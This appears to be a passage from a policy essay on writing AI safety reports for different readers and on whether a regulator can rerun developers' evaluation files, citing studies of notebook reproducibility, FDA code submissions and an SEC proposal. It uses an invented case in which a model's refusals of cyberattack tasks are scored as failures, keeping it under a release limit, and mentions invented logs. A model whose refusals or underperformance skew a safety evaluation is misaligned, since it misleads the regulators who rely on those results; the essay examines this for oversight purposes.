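Two experiments from 2026 tested explanations of AI models rather than reports. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at technical charts with and without explanations written by a language model. With the explanations, their average self-rated understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Self-ratings do not show that anyone understood more, and the extra trust would be a problem if the explanations were wrong.

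*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also scored people's performance by asking them to predict a value and deducting points for the distance from the right answer. It compared explanations that gave a single value with those that gave a range, and only the ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust over a control group. These ranges described how a model's inputs could change and were not confidence intervals, so the result gives only weak support for showing uncertainty in a safety report.

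No published experiment appears to have tested how well officials, business customers or the public understand a safety report on a general-purpose model, or whether the report's format affects their decisions. Companies and governments may have run such tests privately.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 studies with evidence on how documentation works in practice. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with such evidence. Most of the rest had only a completed example, which shows that the format can be filled in but not whether it helps readers.

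Winecoff and Bogen suggest that documentation could inform the people who build on a model, help teams discuss risks with each other, prompt staff to think about ethics, and make development and oversight more careful. These benefits are plausible, but their review found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when a researcher asked, so asking may sometimes work about as well as providing documentation. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan.

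People inside a company often skim the documentation and then ask the developers to explain the rest. A journalist or a small customer usually can't ask the developers, so a public report has to include explanations that an internal one can leave out. Staff who find a problem by reading the documentation may also lack the power to change the product or delay its release. Regulators increasingly have such powers, so there is reason to hope that reports will do more good when regulators read them.

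The review is favourable to interactive documentation, especially for non-technical readers, but it relies partly on the study by Crisan and colleagues, so it should not count as separate confirmation of their result. Winecoff and Bogen also warn that poorly organised interactive documents can overwhelm people, and they call for more research on how to document general-purpose models.

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues measured behaviour outside the laboratory. Besides analysing existing cards on Hugging Face, they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and added them in two batches. Downloads rose significantly after the second batch. The period after the first included the Thanksgiving holiday, when people were less likely to download anything, and the researchers caution that the sample was small. Even a clear rise would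 show only that good cards attract users, whereas a good safety report should sometimes discourage people from using a model.

### Starting from the reader's decision

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, wants companies to decide who a report is for before deciding what to put in it. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a single report cannot serve all of investors allocating money, governments making policy and researchers studying safety. Benchmark scores, for example, may be useful to researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Wallace works for the Partnership, and Allison-Hope advises it as a consultant.

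Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, applies this idea to companies' financial, sustainability and other public reports. The recommendations cover the whole company rather than one model, in four parts: governance, strategy, the management of risks and opportunities, and metrics and targets. Their main principle is *materiality*, taken from existing reporting standards. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The draft recommends that companies leave out anything else, even if a standard lists it, because long disclosures can hide what matters.

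The draft also has a table that matches eight types of report with six kinds of reader. It lists regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers as primary readers of model cards and system cards. Investors and groups such as charities and trade unions often read them too, but are not the main audience. The table has no column for journalists or the general public. Partnership on AI calls the table a general analysis, and it is not based on a survey of readers. If the table is right, system cards are not written for journalists, and a developer that wants to inform the public should write a separate document.

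In the invented report, the 8 refusals are material because the decision to release depends on how the developer scored them. The name of the testing software would matter to a researcher who wanted to repeat the test, but probably not to a journalist.

The principle's weakness is that the company decides what is material, and the invented developer may sincerely believe that refusals don't matter. A regulator should therefore require certain facts in the full report even if the developer considers them immaterial. Materiality is a better guide to the summary, where the developer has to choose what to include.

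### Advice for writers, and what supports it

Most advice on writing for these readers combines a little evidence with a lot of judgement. The table covers five common suggestions.

| Advice | Who benefits most | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Start with the decision and its uncertainty** | Journalists, citizens and busy officials | Experiments favour short documents, but what a safety summary should contain is a judgement |
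| **Define terms in plain words** | Journalists, citizens and companies without specialists | Interviews in which technical language confused readers |
| **Compare the model with earlier ones** | Regulators and companies choosing a model | Judgement; Crisan and colleagues deliberately left such comparisons out of their design |
| **Put warnings beside the results they affect** | Companies building on the model | Analysts liked warnings, but nobody measured whether they made better decisions |
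| **Put detail in layers** | Outside researchers, who need the bottom layer | Mixed; Hugging Face's respondents disagreed about sections that fold away |

The evidence on how to word numbers is stronger. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". The invented developer should therefore write "12 of 40 tasks", which also shows the regulator the size of the test.

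Readers can use a warning most easily when they see it alongside the result. One of the experts interviewed by Crisan and colleagues first thought that a model did well on a particular group, then noticed how few examples the group contained and changed their mind. A hurried reader could easily have stopped at the score. But two of the analysts worried that too much guidance on ethics and safety would give people a false sense of security, so developers should not imply that their warnings cover every possible problem.

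Plain language is less precise. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) present a simpler description of a model and acknowledge that it would not be enough for AI researchers. They think it gives policy readers the basic understanding they need to ask follow-up questions. This seems a sensible aim for the top layer of a safety report, provided that the layers below contain the answers. The two modes of *Evaluation Cards* already work similarly.

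With this advice, the invented developer could replace its one-sentence summary with the following. The score for the previous model is invented too.

> We are releasing this model. It solved 12 of 40 practice cyberattacks, and our previous model solved 7 of them. We release a model only if the top of the likely range for its success rate is below 50%, and this model's range was 18% to 45%. **Warning:** the model refused 8 of the tasks, and we counted these as failures. If it had solved two of those 8, we would not have released it.

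A journalist could write an accurate story from this paragraph, and an official would immediately see how close the decision was. A company that builds on the model would know about the refusals and could ask how easily users get past them. The outside researcher would still need a link to the log. All four would want to know how closely the practice tasks resemble real attacks, so the paragraph should include a sentence about that.

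### Testing one report in three formats

Researchers could find out which format works best by comparing three versions of the same safety report. The first would be ordinary prose with charts. The second would put the main facts in labelled fields with short explanations. The third would let readers open further detail, look at individual test runs and change the developer's scoring of refusals. All three would contain the same facts, so that no version could do better by leaving out difficult material.

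Each version would have a sound and a flawed edition. In the sound edition, the model solves 5 of the 40 tasks and refuses 8, so it would stay within the developer's limit even if it could have solved those 8. In the flawed edition, it solves 12 and refuses 8, and the developer has tested an older version of the model than the one it plans to sell. Each reader would receive one edition in one format, chosen at random, and have 20 minutes to accept the release, object to it or ask for specific information.

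The better format would make readers more likely to accept the sound edition and to question the flawed one. A format that made them accept both more often would raise their trust without improving their judgement. Readers would also answer factual questions, such as how many tasks the model refused, and rate how sure they were of each answer. Researchers could then see whether a format makes people confident when they are wrong, as may have happened with the less experienced participants in the study by Liao and colleagues.

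The experiment would need many readers. Suppose that 60% of readers judge the prose version correctly and that a better format would raise this to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 150 readers per format, or about 200 if they allow for three comparisons. They could recruit that many members of the public, but probably not that many AI regulators. Each regulator could instead read one report in each of the three formats, in random order, with each report describing a different invented model. The random order would also prevent the new design from always coming last.

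Some readers will give a long report to a chatbot and ask for the main points. The researchers should let half of the participants do this and record what they ask. If readers with a chatbot did equally well with all three formats, developers would have less reason to redesign their reports for human readers. If the chatbot's summaries left out the refusals, the case for putting them in the opening paragraph would be stronger.

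## Can a regulator rely on files it can run?

Researchers testing report formats can set up every computer in advance and make sure the interactive version works, but a regulator would have to open files from many companies on its own machines, and perhaps again years later. Scientists, drug companies and financial regulators have tried or considered something similar, with mixed results.

### Why most published notebooks fail

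Scientists publish notebooks partly so that others can repeat their calculations. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, a code-sharing website, removed duplicates, and tried to run 863,878 notebooks written in the programming language Python. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) did the same with notebooks linked to published papers. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) then ran 443 of those notebooks in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs.

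| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without errors | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 208,323 (24.1%) | 34,836 (4.0%) |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 | 1,203 (7.6%) | 879 (5.6%) |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 | 59 (13.3%) | 15 (3.4%) |

In the 2019 study, the most common problem was a software package that was absent or would not load, which stopped 29% of attempts. Another 13% stopped because a data file was not at the location given in the code. About 15% failed because the code referred to something the notebook never defined. This can happen because authors can run the parts of a notebook in any order and delete a part after running it. The deleted part's result stays in the computer's memory, so the notebook still works for the author but not for anyone who starts afresh.

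A list of required software helps less than one might expect. Of the 118,483 notebooks with such a list in the 2019 study, 75,059 failed at installation. Containers fixed the installation problems in 64 of 96 collections of code, but many of their notebooks then stopped because a module or data file was missing. Samuel and colleagues also report a 71.5% success rate for code without a software list. That rate is hard to reconcile with their count of 59 error-free notebooks out of 443, and the count seems safer to rely on.

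The researchers' methods explain some of the low scores. Pimentel and colleagues ran each notebook in the order its author had last used, rather than from top to bottom, and acknowledged that this may have reduced the number of matching results. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that a follow-up by the same team tried other orders and raised the rate from 4.90% to 15.04%. A notebook can also fail a strict comparison for trivial reasons. About a quarter of the 443 notebooks used random numbers, the current time or something else that changes between runs. For example, a notebook that printed today's date would not match even if every finding was correct.

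*Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar, 2025) is more optimistic. Of 42,546 popular notebooks, 81.5% failed as published, but the paper considers only 21.3% beyond repair. (It is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all the notebooks or only of those that failed.) The repairs included asking a language model to invent missing data files so that the code could run. This helps someone who wants to learn from the code, but for a regulator it would be worse than a failure, because a safety notebook that ran on invented scores would produce a figure that had nothing to do with the test.

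These failure rates probably overstate how often official filings would fail. Nobody penalises a scientist whose notebook breaks, and Samuel and Mietchen say that peer reviewers often do not examine notebooks properly. A regulator could require a developer to run its file on a clean computer before sending it, which would catch most of the faults above. A working notebook can also be very useful for checking results. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiology paper whose notebook let others repeat the calculations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

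Even so, running other people's files takes work. The biomedical study's second round took 43 days, with a power failure and several storage faults along the way. Some notebooks ran for days despite a time limit, and the researchers had to exclude them.

### What happened when the FDA ran companies' code

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had much better results with files that people prepared for it. Since 2021, a working group of the R Consortium, which promotes the statistical programming language R, has sent example submissions through the FDA's normal electronic system.

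The first pilot covered the tables, listings and figures that report a trial's results. The group submitted it in November 2021, and the FDA completed its review in March 2022 (Rodriguez, Viyash and Veríssimo, 2023, *Reproducing the R Submissions Pilot 2 Shiny Application using Rhino*). The second included an interactive application that FDA staff could run themselves. R Consortium's *Shiny App Successfully Reviewed by FDA CDER Staff* (2023) announced the FDA's response in September 2023 and said the package was, to the group's knowledge, the first public submission of its kind. The third used R to prepare the datasets for analysis, and the FDA accepted it in August 2024 (Parmar, 2026, *Shiny for Submission*). A fifth pilot, on a new data format, was still under review in March 2026.

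The fourth pilot is the most relevant to the AI Office, because it tried to spare reviewers the work of setting up their computers. The group packaged an application in two ways, as a container and with WebAssembly, which lets a program run in a web browser. According to R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), the FDA found that both were technically feasible but neither removed the need for manual set-up.

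The browser version caused no major problems, though reviewers had to install the right packages and start a web server. The container was harder to use. The usual software for opening it depends on a Windows component that the FDA may not allow on all its computers, and the agency does not currently support installing that software on staff laptops without a paid licence or a free edition. The container also did not build consistently. The FDA concluded that containers may not yet be robust enough for regulatory submissions.

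So the tool that fixed many installation failures for researchers can conflict with an agency's security rules. The AI Office would need to test files on the computers its officials use, because a successful demonstration on a developer's laptop would be weak evidence that the files will run on those computers.

The reviews were also slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The first took about four months, and the letter on the fourth pilot came 11 months after the group resubmitted it. These were experiments, and much of that time may have been spent waiting. But the EU Code generally requires developers to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so an 11-month review could easily end after the developer had replaced the report.

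The people who prepared these files also wanted the pilots to succeed. The FDA's experience is good evidence that a regulator can run an honest company's code, but it does not show whether officials would catch a misleading calculation.

### The SEC's proposal for a Python program

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered making companies file a program with every sale of certain asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans such as mortgages. The 2008 financial crisis had involved many asset-backed securities. The rules for dividing the money among investors, called the *waterfall*, can be complicated. For example, one group may receive everything until the company has repaid it, and heavy defaults may redirect money from one group to another.

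Investors received these rules only in words. To estimate what a security was worth, they had to turn the words into code. The SEC (2010) said that investors often could not do this before they had to decide whether to buy, and that some might make mistakes. The SEC therefore proposed that issuers, the companies selling the securities, file the waterfall as a Python program. Investors would run it with data on the individual loans and their assumptions about defaults and interest rates to calculate the payments to each group.

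Two details of the proposal would suit safety reports. Issuers would have had to supply sample inputs with the expected results, so that investors could check whether the program was working. The SEC also wanted both the program and the written description to be accurate, and would not have let one make up for mistakes in the other. Safety reports would need a similar rule for cases where a developer gives a figure of 30% in the text but its notebook calculates 35%.

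The security arrangements were less convincing. The SEC's filing system bans executable code because it could harm computers. The agency reasoned that Python source code was acceptable because it is readable text that a separate program has to interpret. But the SEC's definition of executable code includes scripts, and a Python script can delete files just as other programs can. The SEC did not plan to run or test the programs before publishing them, so investors would have taken the risk. It asked the public whether that risk was significant.

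Much of the industry objected. Asset Securitization Report's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles* called comments on the program much shriller than those on other parts of the proposal. ACT, a technology trade association, supported more transparency but opposed requiring a single programming language. *Waterfall Computer Program* (2010), a computer scientist's letter to the SEC, called the idea excellent in concept but said Python met only some of the requirements.

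The most detailed criticism came later, in a report attached to an SEC memorandum by Cheng (2015), *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc*. Ryan Bubb, a law professor, wrote the report as a paid consultant to Intex, which had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells software for modelling these securities. He argued that the program would give investors no new information, because issuers already had to disclose the loan data and the payment rules. He also argued that making every issuer write its own program would raise costs, when several companies already sold software that did the same thing.

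According to Bubb, the SEC dropped the program from its revised proposal in August 2011 after fierce opposition. Mondaq's *Regulation AB II* notes that the agency said it would deal with the idea separately. The final 2014 rules left it out, and Cadwalader's *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II* calls it one of the most controversial parts of the proposal. The SEC most likely gave up because of the opposition, since the programs never got far enough for anyone to test whether they worked.

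Bubb's main argument is reasonable for securities but does not apply to AI tests. Anyone with the contract and the loan data can reconstruct a waterfall, but the sentence "the model solved 30% of tasks" does not contain enough information to reconstruct 40 test runs. The objection to a compulsory language is more relevant, but a regulator could avoid it by specifying what data developers must send and letting them produce it with any software.

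The SEC did keep the data requirement. SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on ABS and Credit Rating Agency Rules* explains that the final rules require standardised information on each asset behind several kinds of security, including those backed by mortgages and car loans. In 2009 the SEC also began phasing in a requirement for American companies to tag their financial statements in XBRL, a format that labels each figure as revenue, debt and so on. Software can then collect figures from thousands of companies and check whether totals add up.

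Companies have to pay staff or contractors to tag their data, and they can make mistakes, such as entering a positive number as a negative one. They can also create their own labels where the standard ones do not fit, which makes those figures harder to compare. A false revenue figure under the correct label would also pass the automatic checks. But officials can use tagged data without running any of the company's code, a considerable advantage for a regulator with reason to be cautious.

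### Why an AI test is harder to repeat

A notebook that recalculates figures from saved scores should give the same answer every time, but rerunning the model may not. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's output, but the same request can still produce different text. Servers process requests in groups, and tiny rounding differences between groups can change which word the model picks next. In a long task, one different word early on can lead the model to try a different approach.

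This variation could change the decision about the invented developer's model, which solved 12 of 40 cyberattack tasks. The developer's rule would forbid a release if the model solved 14 or more. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, a second run of the same 40 tasks would produce 14 or more successes about 30% of the time, even if nothing had changed and nobody had cheated.

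The variation would be much smaller if the model always solved ten of the tasks, had an even chance on four, and never solved the rest. It would still average 12 successes, but would reach 14 only about 6% of the time. A regulator cannot tell from one run which description is right. To compare a rerun with the original, the regulator needs several attempts at each task and has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be suspicious.

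The model may also be unavailable. Researchers can usually reinstall an old version of Python, but the weights of most leading models exist only on their developers' computers. Once a developer withdraws a version, outsiders cannot run it unless the developer restores it. The EU Code's ten-year duty to keep records covers descriptions of the model and its evaluations, which are not enough to rerun the 40 tasks. The AI Office would therefore have to arrange any reruns while the version was still available, and specify the filters and tools as well as the weights.

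Computing costs are manageable for short tasks. The 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. At that price, ten attempts at each of the invented developer's tasks would cost about $740. A task that takes an agent many hours would cost far more, and salaries can easily exceed the computing bill. Even the lightest level of outside audit described by Brundage and colleagues costs at least $300,000.

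Safety is a bigger obstacle than cost. A developer's code could damage the regulator's systems, deliberately or by mistake. Rerunning a cyberattack test is also dangerous because the model is supposed to attack something. The July attack on Hugging Face began with such a test at OpenAI, and a regulator with less experience should not assume that it would contain the model better.

### What the AI Office could do now

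Of the three kinds of check, recalculating figures from saved scores is practical now, and the AI Office could ask for it with every important test. The Office could avoid most of the problems with notebooks by writing the program itself. Developers would send a plain table with one row per attempt, giving the task, the model version, the outcome and whether the model refused. The program would count the rows and calculate the interval.

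Officials would then not have to run the company's code or install its software. They could also apply the same formula to every developer and treat refusals the same way. Borrowing from the SEC's proposal, the Office could publish a sample table with the correct answers, so that developers could check their understanding of the format. More complicated statistics, such as METR's time horizons, would still need the developer's own code, which officials should run only on an isolated computer.

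Rescoring the saved outputs is practical for a few tests that matter most to a release. It works best when a program can check the answer, for example by looking for a secret code that the model could find only by breaking into a server. If a language model graded the answers, the regulator would again have to deal with varying results and withdrawn model versions. A grader that mislabelled one answer in 20 would get two of the invented developer's 40 results wrong on average, and two extra successes are enough to block the release.

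For now, the AI Office should reserve full reruns for cases where a result looks doubtful or the stakes are very high, rather than make them a routine part of reviewing reports. Specialists with a secure place to work should do the reruns. The Office needs to remain able to do them because a rerun is the only one of the three checks that could expose an invented log.

A pilot could begin with recalculation and a few rescored tests. The Office should record how many files work the first time on officials' ordinary computers, without help from the developer, and how many hours staff need to get a result. It should also record how much work the developer puts into preparing the files, since a small company may have nobody to spare.

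The most important thing to measure is whether the files help officials find mistakes they would otherwise miss. The Office could use sound and flawed editions, as in the proposed experiment on report formats, and give one group of officials the files and another only the written reports. If both groups found the same errors, the files would not be worth the extra work.

The pilot would need a reasonable number of files to estimate the failure rate. If ten files all worked, the Office could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 26%. With 30 files and no failures, the limit would be about 10%. There may be too few developers to provide 30 reports, but each could send files for several tests. But files from the same company would probably have the same faults, so 30 files from three companies would be weaker evidence than 30 independent files.

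Finally, the Office should open the same files again a year later, on whatever computers it has by then. If many no longer work, it should save its own results and the underlying tables when a report arrives, rather than count on repeating the calculation during an investigation.
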